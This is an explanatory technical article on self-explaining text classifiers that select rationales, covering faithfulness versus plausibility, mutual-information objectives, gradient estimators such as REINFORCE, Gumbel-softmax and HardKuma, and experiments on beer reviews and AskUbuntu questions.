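# Unsupervised rationale extraction and self-explaining neural networks: why accurate prediction does not guarantee faithful explanation

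## Rationales, and what makes an explanation faithful

Unsupervised rationale extraction is a method for building text classifiers that give a reason along with each prediction. The reason, called a *rationale*, is a part of the input, usually a few words, that the model selects and presents as the basis of its prediction. The model consists of two neural networks. The *extractor* (also called a generator, selector or explainer) takes the whole text as input and selects the rationale, and the *predictor* assigns a label from the rationale alone. The method dates from 2016, and much of the research since then concerns the problem that such a model can predict accurately and still give a misleading reason.

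Text classification means assigning one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as spam or not spam. A neural network for the task starts with arbitrary internal numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts them over many examples until the outputs come close to the labels in the data. Much of the work on rationales uses reviews from the website BeerAdvocate, whose users rate a beer for appearance, smell, palate and taste, and also overall. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, reproduce a review that gave a beer five stars for its look and four for its smell. Condensed to ten words, it runs:

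> Pleasant ruby color with a brilliant finish. Aroma of caramel.

Suppose the label is a rating of appearance alone, either positive or negative. Here it is positive, and most readers would point to *pleasant ruby color* as the reason. *Aroma of caramel* describes smell, which is rated separately.

### Explaining afterwards, or along the way

An ordinary classifier returns only a label, so explanations are usually produced after training. One method deletes each word in turn and records how much the output changes. Another computes gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in a word's numerical representation. A third fits a simple model that imitates the classifier on similar texts. The result is typically a score for each word. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this *attribution* and treats it as much narrower than explanation. These methods have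 the large practical advantage of working on existing models, but the explanation comes from a separate procedure and may not match what the classifier did.

A self-explaining model produces its explanation in the course of making its prediction. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) contrasts "inherent" interpretability, as in decision trees and linear models, with explanation after the fact. A person can follow every branch of a decision tree or read every coefficient of a linear model. Rationale extraction offers less, because both of its networks are opaque and only the material passed between them is visible. Someone who finds *pleasant ruby color* in the rationale knows what the predictor received, but not why the extractor chose those words or how the predictor used them.

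### Rationales that people mark

The word "rationale" comes from earlier work in which people selected the rationales by hand. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted each training example to provide more information than its label. One of them highlighted the phrases in 1,800 film reviews that gave a reader reason to see or avoid the film, between eight and nine per review on average. The team then made copies of each review, each with one highlighted phrase deleted. They required the classifier, which scored a review by a weighted sum over its words, to be less confident about each copy than about the original, by a set margin. With the full training set, accuracy on unseen reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%.

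The classifier did worse when the team trained it on the highlighted phrases alone than when they trained it on everything *except* those phrases, a side result that matters more for later work. The words a person would cite as reasons were evidently useful, but they were not enough to learn the task from. In *Modeling Annotators*, Zaidan and Eisner (2008) then built a statistical model of how an annotator picks rationales.

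Lei and colleagues call their method of selecting words "unsupervised" because the training data contains no such highlights. Predicting the ratings is still ordinary supervised learning, since every beer review comes with them. Human marks are used only for testing, on about a thousand reviews in which annotators had noted the aspect each sentence covers. Training without highlights saves considerable work, because highlighting roughly doubled the working time of three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed, and the beer collection holds some 1.5 million reviews. But without highlights, nothing in the training data distinguishes a good reason from any other selection of words that lowers the prediction error.

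### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers routinely conflate the two.

A hypothetical case shows that an explanation can look reasonable without being faithful. A classifier comes with a heat-map that colors the words of a text by their supposed importance. In fact, the map highlights random content words when the classifier's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the sensible-looking maps and be wary of the others, so they make better decisions with the system than they otherwise would. The maps are useful, but none of them reflects how the classifier reached its answer. Conversely, if a beer classifier really relied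 on the full stop after *finish*, a rationale consisting of that full stop would be faithful but would convince nobody.

Jacovi and Goldberg suspect that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind. They give the example of a judge who consults a model about the risk of reoffending and mistakes its explanation for its actual reasoning. They conclude that human judgment should play no part in testing faithfulness, because anyone able to judge it would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also think models with built-in explanations need testing, since "inherently interpretable" is a claim that has to be checked. Common tests remove words from the input and measure how the prediction changes. A rationale has *sufficiency* if it alone supports the same prediction as the whole input, and *comprehensiveness* if the rest of the input contains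 little evidence for the label. Because every explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect none to pass every test, and they call for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of giving a yes or no.

### True to the model, or true to the data

Even setting plausibility aside, "why this label?" can be a question about what the model used or about what links text and label in the data. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) makes this distinction for Shapley values, a technique from game theory that divides a prediction among the input features. The calculation needs the model's expected output when only some features are known, so the unknown features must be filled in. One variant fills them in without regard to the known features, while the other uses values that usually accompany the known ones.

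The choice of variant can determine whether a feature gets any importance. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, deliberately leaving out body mass index. The first variant gives body mass index no importance, which correctly describes the model. The second gives it some, because body mass index is correlated with waist size, which the model does use. Neither result is a mistake. An applicant whom a bank has refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about any one model, and in a simulation with 40 causal genes among 1,000, the second variant recovered more of them. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) still uses the distinction. It presents a method that works without access to the model, so its explanations can at best be true to the data.

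Rationale papers tend to conflate the words a model used with the words that are evidence for the correct label. Lei and colleagues require that the selected words lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text, which is a condition on the model. But in training they minimize the distance between the prediction and the reviewer's own rating, which comes from the data. The difference hardly matters when the model is right. When it is wrong, a rationale that shows what the model used has to account for the error, while one based on the data should point to evidence for the correct label.

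The ratings for different aspects of a beer have an average correlation of 63.5%, so a model could predict appearance fairly well from words about smell. For such a model, *aroma of caramel* would be a faithful rationale and would reflect a real regularity in the data, even though it is no reason to call the beer good-looking. A feature that correlates with the label without being a reason for it is called a *shortcut*.

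### What the predictor cannot receive

The two-network design is attractive because it guarantees what the predictor receives as input. Let x be the text and m a mask, a list with a 1 for each selected word and a 0 for every other. The predictor f receives only m ∘ x, the text with all unselected words blanked out, and returns f(m ∘ x). Suppose the rationale is *pleasant ruby color*. If someone changes the unselected word *caramel* to *cardboard* and the mask stays the same, the predictor's input and output stay the same too. This follows from the design, so no statistical test is needed. Jacovi and Goldberg observe in a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), that the literature accepts a highlight as faithful precisely because the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input.

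*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this property "certification of exclusion" and defines it as unselected input contributing nothing to the prediction. Taken literally, this is too strong, because the extractor reads the entire text. The word *cardboard* could lead it to select something else, which may change the prediction. The guarantee covers the predictor once the selection is fixed, but not how the extractor made that selection.

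Attention weights, the obvious alternative in 2016, come with no such guarantee. Many networks use these numbers, which sum to one, to weight the words of a text before combining them, and researchers had long read a high weight as a sign of importance. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that in recurrent networks the weights agreed only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. In one negative film review, they could move the weight from *waste* to *was* without changing the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that no trained model had produced those substitute weights. They then trained whole models that matched the original predictions with different attention, though the differences were less extreme. When they used the resulting weights to guide a simpler word-by-word model, it did much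 worse than with the original weights on three of four datasets. They concluded that attention provides *an* explanation, not *the* explanation, and that the dispute depends on whether one wants plausible or faithful explanations. The survey by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), *Is Attention Explanation?*, adds that the answer varies with the task, and reports unfavorable findings for classifying single texts, the case that matters here. Kadem and Zheng (2026) regard attention as a partial signal that needs testing by intervention, while *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes its standing as contested.

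### Information, in bits

To train an extractor without human marks, one needs a number that is high when the selected words are informative about the label. Information theory supplies it. The *entropy* of a label Y measures how uncertain it is:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

If half of all beers get a positive verdict on appearance, the entropy of the verdict is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. If 90% do, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because guessing "positive" is usually right.

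*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces the entropy of another. Take the evenly split beers, and suppose the extractor always selects the phrase about color, which is either praise or complaint. Suppose also that the phrase agrees with the verdict nine times in ten, whichever way it points. After reading it, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the rationale Z carries

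I(Y; Z) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

If the phrase about aroma agrees with the appearance verdict seven times in ten, selecting it leaves 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the verdict and so provides only 0.12 bits of information. A comma that occurs equally often under both labels provides none. Under the *maximum mutual information criterion*, the best rationale is the selection with the highest I(Y; Z), subject to limits on length and usually a preference for unbroken phrases.

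Nobody can compute H(Y | Z) directly for real text, because the true probabilities are unknown, so training uses *cross-entropy* instead. For each example, the predictor assigns a probability to every label, and the loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct one. The loss is 0.15 bits if that probability was 0.9, 1 bit if it was 0.5, and 3.3 bits if it was 0.1. In the color example, a predictor that always puts 0.9 on the label the phrase suggests has an average loss of 0.47 bits, which equals H(Y | Z). One that puts 0.99 on that label has the same 90% accuracy, but its average loss is 0.68 bits, because each mistake adds 6.6 bits instead of 3.3. Average cross-entropy cannot fall below H(Y | Z), and equals it when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

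H(Y) is fixed by the data, so the selection that leaves the least uncertainty about Y also has the most mutual information with it. *Joint training for accuracy* means adjusting the extractor and predictor together to reduce the same prediction error. If that error is cross-entropy, both networks are flexible enough, and training finds the best possible solution, then the extractor learns the selection that is best under the criterion. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* restates this result, then shows how training can get stuck before reaching it.

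### Scoring against human marks

Tests of the finished extractor mostly compare its selection with words that people marked. Suppose an annotator marks *pleasant*, *ruby*, *color*, *brilliant* and *finish* in the beer review as bearing on appearance, and the extractor selects *ruby*, *color*, *finish* and *caramel*. Three of the four selected words are among the marked words, so the extractor's *precision* is 75%. It found three of the five marked words, so its *recall* is 60%. *F1* combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. *Human-overlap F1* is usually reported on a scale from 0 to 100, where this score is 67. The *selection rate*, which many papers call sparsity, is the share of the input that the extractor selects, here 40%.

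An extractor that selected all ten words would have 50% precision and 100% recall, and its F1 would again be 67. An F1 score therefore means little without the selection rate, and extractors are comparable only at similar rates.

Human highlights are a loose standard. Zaidan and colleagues had four people annotate the same film reviews and counted two highlights as matching if they overlapped at all. The most sparing annotator marked about 5 phrases per review and the most thorough about 11. Of the sparing annotator's phrases, 80% matched one of the thorough annotator's, but only 40% of the thorough annotator's phrases matched one of the sparing annotator's. An extractor that selected the sparing annotator's phrases would get an F1 of about 53 when scored against the thorough annotator. In four places, two annotators highlighted overlapping words in support of opposite verdicts. One of these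 was in a sentence that conceded the film's "numerous flaws" before praising it. Lei and colleagues chose beer reviews partly to limit such ambiguity, since people can usually agree on which sentence is about the color. Even there, a high F1 is evidence of plausibility, meaning that the selected words look right to people.

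## 2016: an extractor trained only to make predictions accurate

Lei and colleagues presented their model in November 2016 at EMNLP, a conference on natural language processing. The training data didn't mark which words to select, so the extractor had to learn from one number for each selection it made, the error of the resulting prediction plus a penalty for long or scattered selections.

### The two networks and their cost

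The extractor gives every word a probability of selection. It contains two recurrent networks, which process a text word by word while updating a running summary. One runs through the review from left to right and the other from right to left, so their summaries at word t, together called h_t, cover the word and its surroundings on both sides. A weighted sum of the numbers in h_t then passes through the sigmoid function σ, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1:

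p(m_t = 1 | x) = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here m_t is the mask's entry for word t, while w and b are parameters.

Lei and colleagues built two versions of the extractor. The independent version draws each word separately, so the probability of a whole mask is the product of the probabilities for its words. If *ruby* has a probability of 0.9 and *color* 0.8, then 26% of draws contain one word without the other. The recurrent version adds another network that tracks earlier choices, so that each word's probability also depends on them. Once *ruby* is selected, *color* can become almost certain to be selected too, which keeps the phrase whole.

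The predictor is a recurrent network too. It processes the selected words and converts its final summary into a rating between 0 and 1, the range to which the team had rescaled the stars. For a review x with true rating y, the cost of a mask m is

cost(m) = (f(m ∘ x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ m_t + λ₂ Σ |m_t − m_{t−1}|

The squared difference is the prediction error. If the predictor returns ratings for several aspects, the error is the sum of their squared differences. λ₁ is the penalty for each selected word, and λ₂ is the penalty for each switch between selected and unselected words, which discourages fragmented selections.

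In the beer experiments λ₁ was 0.0002, 0.0003 or 0.0004, and λ₂ was twice as large. With the middle setting, two selections from the five-word text *a pleasant ruby color throughout* compare as follows:

| Selection | Mask | Words | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *pleasant ruby* | 0 1 1 0 0 | 2 × 0.0003 | 2 × 0.0006 | 0.0018 |
| *pleasant*, *color* | 0 1 0 1 0 | 2 × 0.0003 | 4 × 0.0006 | 0.0030 |

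Neither part of the penalty depends on what the words mean. Extending *pleasant ruby* to *pleasant ruby color* adds only 0.0003, whereas selecting an isolated word adds 0.0015. A prediction that is half a star off on the five-star scale has an error of 0.1 after rescaling, and so a squared error of 0.01. Selecting an isolated word therefore lowers the total loss if it reduces the prediction's error from 0.50 stars to less than about 0.46.

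### Estimating the gradient from sampled masks

Training changes the parameters of both networks in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. This works for the predictor because, with a fixed mask, the error changes smoothly with every parameter. The extractor's parameters affect the loss only through the mask, which is made of zeros and ones. A small change to them may raise a word's probability of being selected from 0.60 to 0.61, but the mask already drawn stays the same, and so does the error. The expected loss, averaged over all possible masks, does change smoothly, but a ten-word text has 1,024 masks and a beer review of average length (145 words) has more than 10⁴³, too many to evaluate.

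Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks. Let ∇ stand for the derivative with respect to the extractor's parameters. These parameters affect the probability of a mask but not its cost, so

∇E[cost(m)] = Σ cost(m) ∇p(m | x)

where the sum runs over all masks. By the rule for the derivative of a logarithm, ∇log p = ∇p / p, and so p ∇log p can take the place of ∇p:

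∇E[cost(m)] = Σ p(m | x) cost(m) ∇log p(m | x) = E[cost(m) ∇log p(m | x)]

The last expression is an average over masks that the extractor draws, so a few draws give an unbiased estimate of it. Each draw requires computing only the mask's cost and its probability.

Machine learning researchers mostly call this estimator REINFORCE, after a 1992 algorithm by Ronald Williams. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of such methods, traces it to several groups in the 1960s, including one working on nuclear reactor design.

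The gradient estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can have the wrong sign. Take a text of one word, which the extractor selects with probability 0.5. Suppose the cost is 0.02 with the word and 0.05 without it, so training should raise the probability. Let a be the input to the sigmoid that produces this probability. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to a is 0.5 for a draw that includes the word and −0.5 for a draw that omits it. Multiplying each derivative by the cost of its draw gives estimates of 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 with the word and 0.05 × (−0.5) = −0.025 without it. Their average, −0.0075, is the exact gradient, which is negative, so a should increase. But the draws that include the word, half of the total, give a positive estimate and so decrease a.

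The problem in this example is that both costs are positive, so every draw makes its own mask less likely, only by different amounts. Subtracting a constant, called a *baseline*, from the cost helps. With a baseline of 0.035, both draws give a gradient estimate of exactly −0.0075. Subtracting any constant leaves the average estimate unchanged, because the expected value of ∇log p is zero.

A real review is much harder, since a single loss value has to guide about 145 decisions at once. If a draw includes *ruby* and a dozen useless words, the high loss counts against *ruby* too. According to the 2019 survey, when the loss is a sum of D terms, the variance of the estimate can grow with D². Lei and colleagues mention variance reduction only as a possible addition to their method. In *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation*, He and Wu (2026) still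 describe estimators of this type as unbiased but often highly variable, with remedies that require more samples or more careful design. Later work on rationales turned largely to approximations that let gradients pass through the selection, such as the Gumbel-softmax, which *MIL-BERT* (2026) credits with displacing REINFORCE.

### From prediction error to mutual information

Lei and colleagues formulated their objective as an error plus a penalty. The interpretation in terms of information came afterwards. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, call maximum mutual information the most commonly used criterion for rationales, and credit Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, with showing that the 2016 design maximizes it. (*Learning to Explain* is itself about explaining an existing model, so Y there is that model's output and not a label from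 the data.)

The argument is short if the loss is cross-entropy. Let p(y | Z) be the true probability of label y given the rationale Z, and q(y | Z) the probability that the predictor assigns. Then

E[−log₂ q(Y | Z)] = H(Y | Z) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average number of extra bits that the predictor loses by using q when the truth is p. It is never negative, as *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) recalls in a proof about a related model. For the overconfident predictor described earlier, it accounts for 0.21 of the 0.68 bits of loss. The definition of mutual information then gives

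I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − loss

Lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information I(Y; Z). With the best possible predictor for each selection, the bound equals the mutual information, so minimizing the loss maximizes I(Y; Z).

That last step depends on several conditions. The predictor must be flexible enough, as both Chang and colleagues and *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) state explicitly. It must also have reached its optimum for the selection being evaluated, but in practice the two networks change together, so a selection can look bad merely because the predictor has not yet learned to use it. The averages must be taken over the true distribution of texts and labels, which a finite set of reviews only approximates. Finally, the length penalty must act as a limit within which the extractor looks for the most information. With a fixed penalty per word, as in the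 2016 objective, training will give up some information whenever the penalty for the words that carry it outweighs their benefit to prediction.

Another gap is that Lei and colleagues trained on squared error, not cross-entropy. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average rating among reviews with the same rationale, and the remaining error is the variance around that average. *Feature Selection in the Contrastive Analysis Setting* (2023), a paper on choosing informative measurements in fields such as genetics, relates this variance to mutual information. For a given variance, the Gaussian distribution has the most entropy, so a small squared error puts an upper bound on H(Y | Z) and therefore a lower bound on I(Y; Z). The paper cautions that the lower bound can be negative, which makes it uninformative, and that the result supports only a rough intuition.

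A rationale can carry information about a rating without reducing squared error. Suppose half of all beers are rated 0.5, a quarter 0 and a quarter 1. A rationale that reveals only whether the reviewer felt strongly, not in which direction, separates the middling ratings from the extreme ones and so carries one bit of information. But the average rating is 0.5 in both groups, so the best prediction and its squared error stay the same. However, if a rationale lets the predictor do better than always guessing the overall average, it must carry some information about the rating. Later papers mostly avoid the issue by turning the ratings into positive and negative labels and training with cross-entropy. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) also uses cross-entropy to write out what it calls the standard framework.

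### The beer-review experiment

The reviews come from *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews* (2012), for which McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky collected 1,586,259 reviews by 33,387 users. To find out which aspect each sentence discusses, they first paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to label 1,000 reviews. These labels matched the researchers' own in only about 30% of cases, hardly better than chance. The researchers then hired two people who could answer some simple questions about beer. The two independently labeled the same 1,000 reviews in about 40 hours, and their agreement was 0.93 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Lei and colleagues used 994 annotated reviews as their test set.

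The best network that read the full text predicted ratings with a mean squared error of 0.0087, equivalent to being a little under half a star off. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier that here weighted single words and word pairs, had an error of 0.0100 even with about six times as much training data. The joint model came close to the best full-text result while passing only a small part of each review to its predictor.

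For the main test, the team trained a separate model for each of three aspects and measured precision against the sentence labels. They also tested the support vector machine, which selected the words and word pairs with the highest weights, and a network with attention, which selected the words with the highest attention weights. They adjusted all methods to select about the same amount of text.

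| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Extractor, independent selection | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Extractor, recurrent selection | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| *Selection rate* | *13–14%* | *7%* | *7%* |

The extractor beat attention on every aspect, and its recurrent version did so by 7 to 16 percentage points. Recurrent selection learned faster, but independent selection nearly caught up by the end. Both had low precision early in training, and it rose as the training objective fell. The team used the objective on held-out reviews, not the sentence labels, to decide when to stop training, so on this data a lower objective went with better rationales.

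The measure is lenient because it counts every word and punctuation mark in an appearance sentence as correct, even *the* or a comma. High precision therefore shows that the extractor found the right topic, but not that it found the words that express the verdict. Lei and colleagues did not report recall. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* reports that appearance sentences make up about 18% of the text, which would make the recurrent extractor's recall roughly 75%.

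According to the same paper, the task is relatively easy because each aspect usually has its own sentence with a clear verdict, so an extractor can rely on topic words and still pass on everything the predictor needs. The paper's reimplementation of the 2016 model reached 90.1% precision for appearance when it selected 10% of the words. With only positive and negative labels, precision was 86.1%. A rating on a fine scale gives the extractor more information about each selection than a binary label does.

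### Removing the correlations first

These results came from selected subsets of the reviews McAuley and colleagues had collected. In the full collection, the correlation between ratings averages 63.5% and reaches 79.1% for taste and the overall score. Lei and colleagues expected such correlations to confuse a model trained on all the reviews, so they built a less correlated subset for each aspect. They fitted a linear formula that predicts, for example, the appearance rating from the other four ratings, and kept the reviews for which its predictions were most wrong. These are reviews of beers that look good and taste bad, or the reverse. They stopped adding reviews when the correlation in the subset began to rise sharply, which left 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect out of 1.58 million. They dropped taste because its correlation with the overall score remained above 50%.

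This step was needed because the criterion gives no reason to prefer words about color over words about smell when both predict appearance equally well. Chang and colleagues later trained the same design on 10,000 reviews from the *more* correlated half of the collection, with positive and negative labels and rationales of ten consecutive words. It predicted appearance correctly for 75.2% of the validation reviews, but only 13.5% of the words it selected were about appearance, slightly less than if it had picked words at random.

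Training for accuracy therefore led the extractor to the right sentences only after people had decided which sentences were wrong and removed reviews from the data accordingly. The method was still unsupervised in the sense that no one marked any words, but the choice of reviews relied on people's knowledge that a beer's smell should not affect the rating of its appearance. They could select reviews this way because BeerAdvocate asks its users to rate smell separately. The same procedure could not have found a shortcut that no one rates, such as the name of a fashionable brewery.

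### Similar questions on AskUbuntu

The second experiment used AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system. The task was to find earlier questions similar to a new one. The dataset had 167,000 questions and 16,000 pairs that users had identified as similar. The second network turned the selected words into a list of numbers instead of predicting a label, and training brought the lists for similar questions closer together than those for unrelated ones. For each test question, the model ranked 20 candidates. The ranking was scored by mean average precision, which is higher when the similar questions are nearer the top.

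Using only the question titles gave a score of 60.0, and using only the full text below the title gave 53.0. Rationales from the recurrent extractor scored 54.6 with about 12% of the words and 55.6 with about 33%. The independent version scored 53.6 and 52.6 in two reported runs, so its advantage over the full text was small or absent. The extractor could also select words from the title, but all these rationales scored lower than the title alone. Some of its choices were still sensible, such as error messages that appear only further down in a question. The forum data has no human annotations of rationales, and Lei and colleagues judged the rationales by retrieval performance alone, assuming that better rationales would improve retrieval. The experiment therefore cannot be used to detect a rationale that works well for the model but explains nothing.

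The beer experiment showed that an extractor can learn to find the relevant sentences without human annotations, and that a predictor can do nearly as well with those few words as with the full review. However, each aspect had its own sentence in these reviews, and the strongest correlations had been removed. Lei and colleagues state that they assume a short selection is interpretable and concentrate on making it sufficient. But they measured sufficiency with a predictor that had trained together with the extractor and had seen only its selections.

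## 2018 to 2021: better ways to train the choice of words

Lei and colleagues trained their extractor with noisy gradient estimates because exact gradients cannot pass through the mask of zeros and ones that links the extractor to the predictor. Between 2018 and 2021, several groups replaced those estimates or reduced their noise. Training became steadier, and users could set the length of a rationale in advance. Most of the new methods still treated a selection as good if it led to an accurate prediction.

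### From a jump to a slope

If the random draw is held fixed, a small change in a word's selection probability almost never changes the mask. The derivative of the word's mask entry is therefore zero except where the entry jumps from 0 to 1. Ordinary training multiplies the derivatives along the path from the loss back to the extractor's parameters, so this zero makes the whole product zero.

The Gumbel-softmax, the subject of *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), replaces the jump with a slope. Take a word with selection probability 0.6:

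1. Draw a random number for each option, say 0.5 for keeping the word and 0.4 for dropping it. Convert each into "Gumbel noise" with the formula g = −ln(−ln u), which gives 0.367 and 0.087.
2. Add the logarithm of each option's probability. Keeping the word scores ln 0.6 + 0.367 = −0.144, and dropping it scores ln 0.4 + 0.087 = −0.829. Always choosing the higher score would keep the word in exactly 60% of draws.
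3. Instead of choosing, divide the difference between the scores by a number τ, called the temperature, and apply the sigmoid function: m = σ(0.685/τ).

With τ = 1, the mask entry is 0.665, and raising p to 0.61 raises it to 0.674, so the extractor gets a gradient. With τ = 0.1, the entry is 0.9989 and rises only to 0.9993. A low temperature approximates real selection well but often leaves little gradient. A high temperature pushes every entry toward 0.5, so the predictor learns from half-selected words that it won't see once the selection is final. The entry also never reaches exactly zero, so during training the predictor still receives a faint trace of each "dropped" word. The guarantee that it cannot receive dropped words holds only after rounding.

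### Words, image patches and columns of a table

Chen and colleagues used the Gumbel-softmax in L2X, their 2018 method for explaining an existing classifier. The user chooses k, the number of features to select. During training, L2X makes k soft draws, each concentrated on one feature, and gives every feature the highest value it received in any draw. Two draws can concentrate on the same feature, so the draws may select fewer than k features. After training, L2X takes the k features with the largest weights.

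L2X selected ten words from each film review, which averaged 231 words. With all other words blanked out, the original classifier made the same prediction on more than 90% of the test reviews. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier 84.4% of the time, slightly more often than people who read the whole review (83.3%). For images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, keeping four of 49 patches preserved 95.8% of the classifier's predictions. These figures measure agreement with the classifier, not accuracy. L2X was tested on the original classifier rather than on a predictor trained alongside the extractor, which made the test harder than the one in the 2016 paper. Even so, later researchers showed that L2X can learn to classify digits from a single pixel.

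Chen and colleagues also made artificial tables with ten columns. In one, the first column determined whether the label depended on columns two to five or on columns six to nine, so no single list of important columns was right for every row. L2X was better at finding the relevant columns in this table than the five other explanation methods they tried.

A fixed k is awkward when some inputs need more evidence than others. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected features vary from one input to the next. It keeps hard, sampled masks and reduces the noise in training with a third network, a predictor that receives the full input. *Is Interpretable Machine Learning Effective at Feature Selection for Neural Learning-to-Rank?* (2024) describes the extractor as learning from the gap between the two predictors' losses, with a penalty for selecting more features. If a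 confusing input has a loss of 1.1 bits with all features and 1.2 with the selected ones, the mask is responsible for only 0.1 bits. Subtracting the full-input loss works like the baseline in REINFORCE, except that the amount subtracted now depends on the input.

*Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) shows that L2X and two other methods, despite their different derivations, all raise a lower bound on the probability that a model assigns to the labels. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that L2X maximizes mutual information with the real label only if the classifier and the auxiliary predictor both give the true probabilities.

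### Exact zeros and a target length

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, wanted masks with real zeros and ones that could still be trained by ordinary gradients. They started from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which produces numbers between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, a and b, which the extractor computes for each word. A uniform random number u becomes a mask entry in three steps:

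k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

m = min(1, max(0, t))

The second step stretches the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and the third clips whatever falls outside 0 and 1. With a = b = 0.5, three draws turn out like this:

| u | k | Stretched value t | Mask entry m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.036 | −0.057 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 1.076 | 1 |

About 16% of draws give exactly 0 and 21% give exactly 1. These draws pass no gradient from the prediction error back to the extractor, because the clipped value is constant beyond the limits. The draws in between do pass a gradient, and because the clipped value has no jumps, the gradient averaged over all draws is correct. However, the extractor learns very little from the prediction error about a word whose draws are nearly always 0.

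The length penalty has no such gap. It uses the probability that a word gets a nonzero entry. A short formula in a and b gives this probability without any draws, and for the word in the table it is 0.84. Adding up the probabilities for all the words in the text gives the expected number of selected words, and dividing by the length of the text gives the expected selection rate R.

In the 2016 model the penalty weight was fixed, and it took trial and error to find a weight that produced rationales of the right length. Bastings and colleagues instead fixed the target rate r and added λ(R − r) to the loss. Training adjusts the two networks to lower the total loss and adjusts λ to raise it. When the extractor selects too much, λ grows and each selected word adds more to the loss. When it selects too little, λ shrinks. They tried the same scheme with the 2016 model's sampled masks, but training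 became unstable and sometimes ended with every word selected.

On the beer reviews, the new method, HardKuma, hit its target selection rates of 13% for appearance and 7% for smell and palate. Its precision was 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate, against 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% for the researchers' own version of the 2016 model. Another task was to classify sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. With about 40% of the text, HardKuma scored 45.8% on the test set and the sampled version 42.2%, while a network with the full text scored 47.4%. The words HardKuma dropped were mostly neutral. However, if a fractional value is the most likely outcome for a word, the finished model passes the word on at partial strength instead of fully keeping or dropping it.

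### Making it costly to select too little

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, derived their length control from information theory. The information bottleneck is a principle for compressing an input X into a representation Z by minimizing

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y)

so that Z carries much information about the label and little else about the input. Neither quantity can be computed exactly, and the loss that they actually minimize is the cross-entropy of the prediction plus a weighted penalty. Their extractor selects whole sentences. If p is the probability of selecting a sentence and π the desired selection rate, the penalty for that sentence is

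p log₂(p/π) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − π))

With π = 0.2, the penalty for a sentence is zero at p = 0.2, 1.65 bits at p = 0.9 and 0.32 bits at p = 0. Ignoring a sentence is therefore penalized too, whereas a penalty per word always favors selecting less. The total penalty is lowest when every sentence has the same 20% chance of being selected, regardless of its content, so the extractor departs from that only where the prediction improves enough to outweigh the penalty. Paranjape and colleagues point out that this limits how much the mask depends on the text, which is not the same as limiting the information in the selected sentences. For example, a mask that always keeps every sentence does not depend on the text at all. In practice, setting π low rules out such a mask.

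They trained with the Gumbel-softmax, after finding REINFORCE unstable, and built both networks from BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text. For comparison they trained a version with a conventional penalty that applies only above the target rate. The last three columns give F1 scores for the predicted labels, with both methods restricted to the target rate at test time:

| Task | Target rate | Rate reached, conventional | Rate reached, bottleneck | Score, conventional | Score, bottleneck | Score, full text |
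|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking factual claims | 20% | 17% | 21% | 83.3 | 84.7 | 89.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 25% | 11% | 26% | 61.7 | 62.1 | 66.8 |
| Film reviews | 40% | 38% | 42% | 81.8 | 84.0 | 91.0 |
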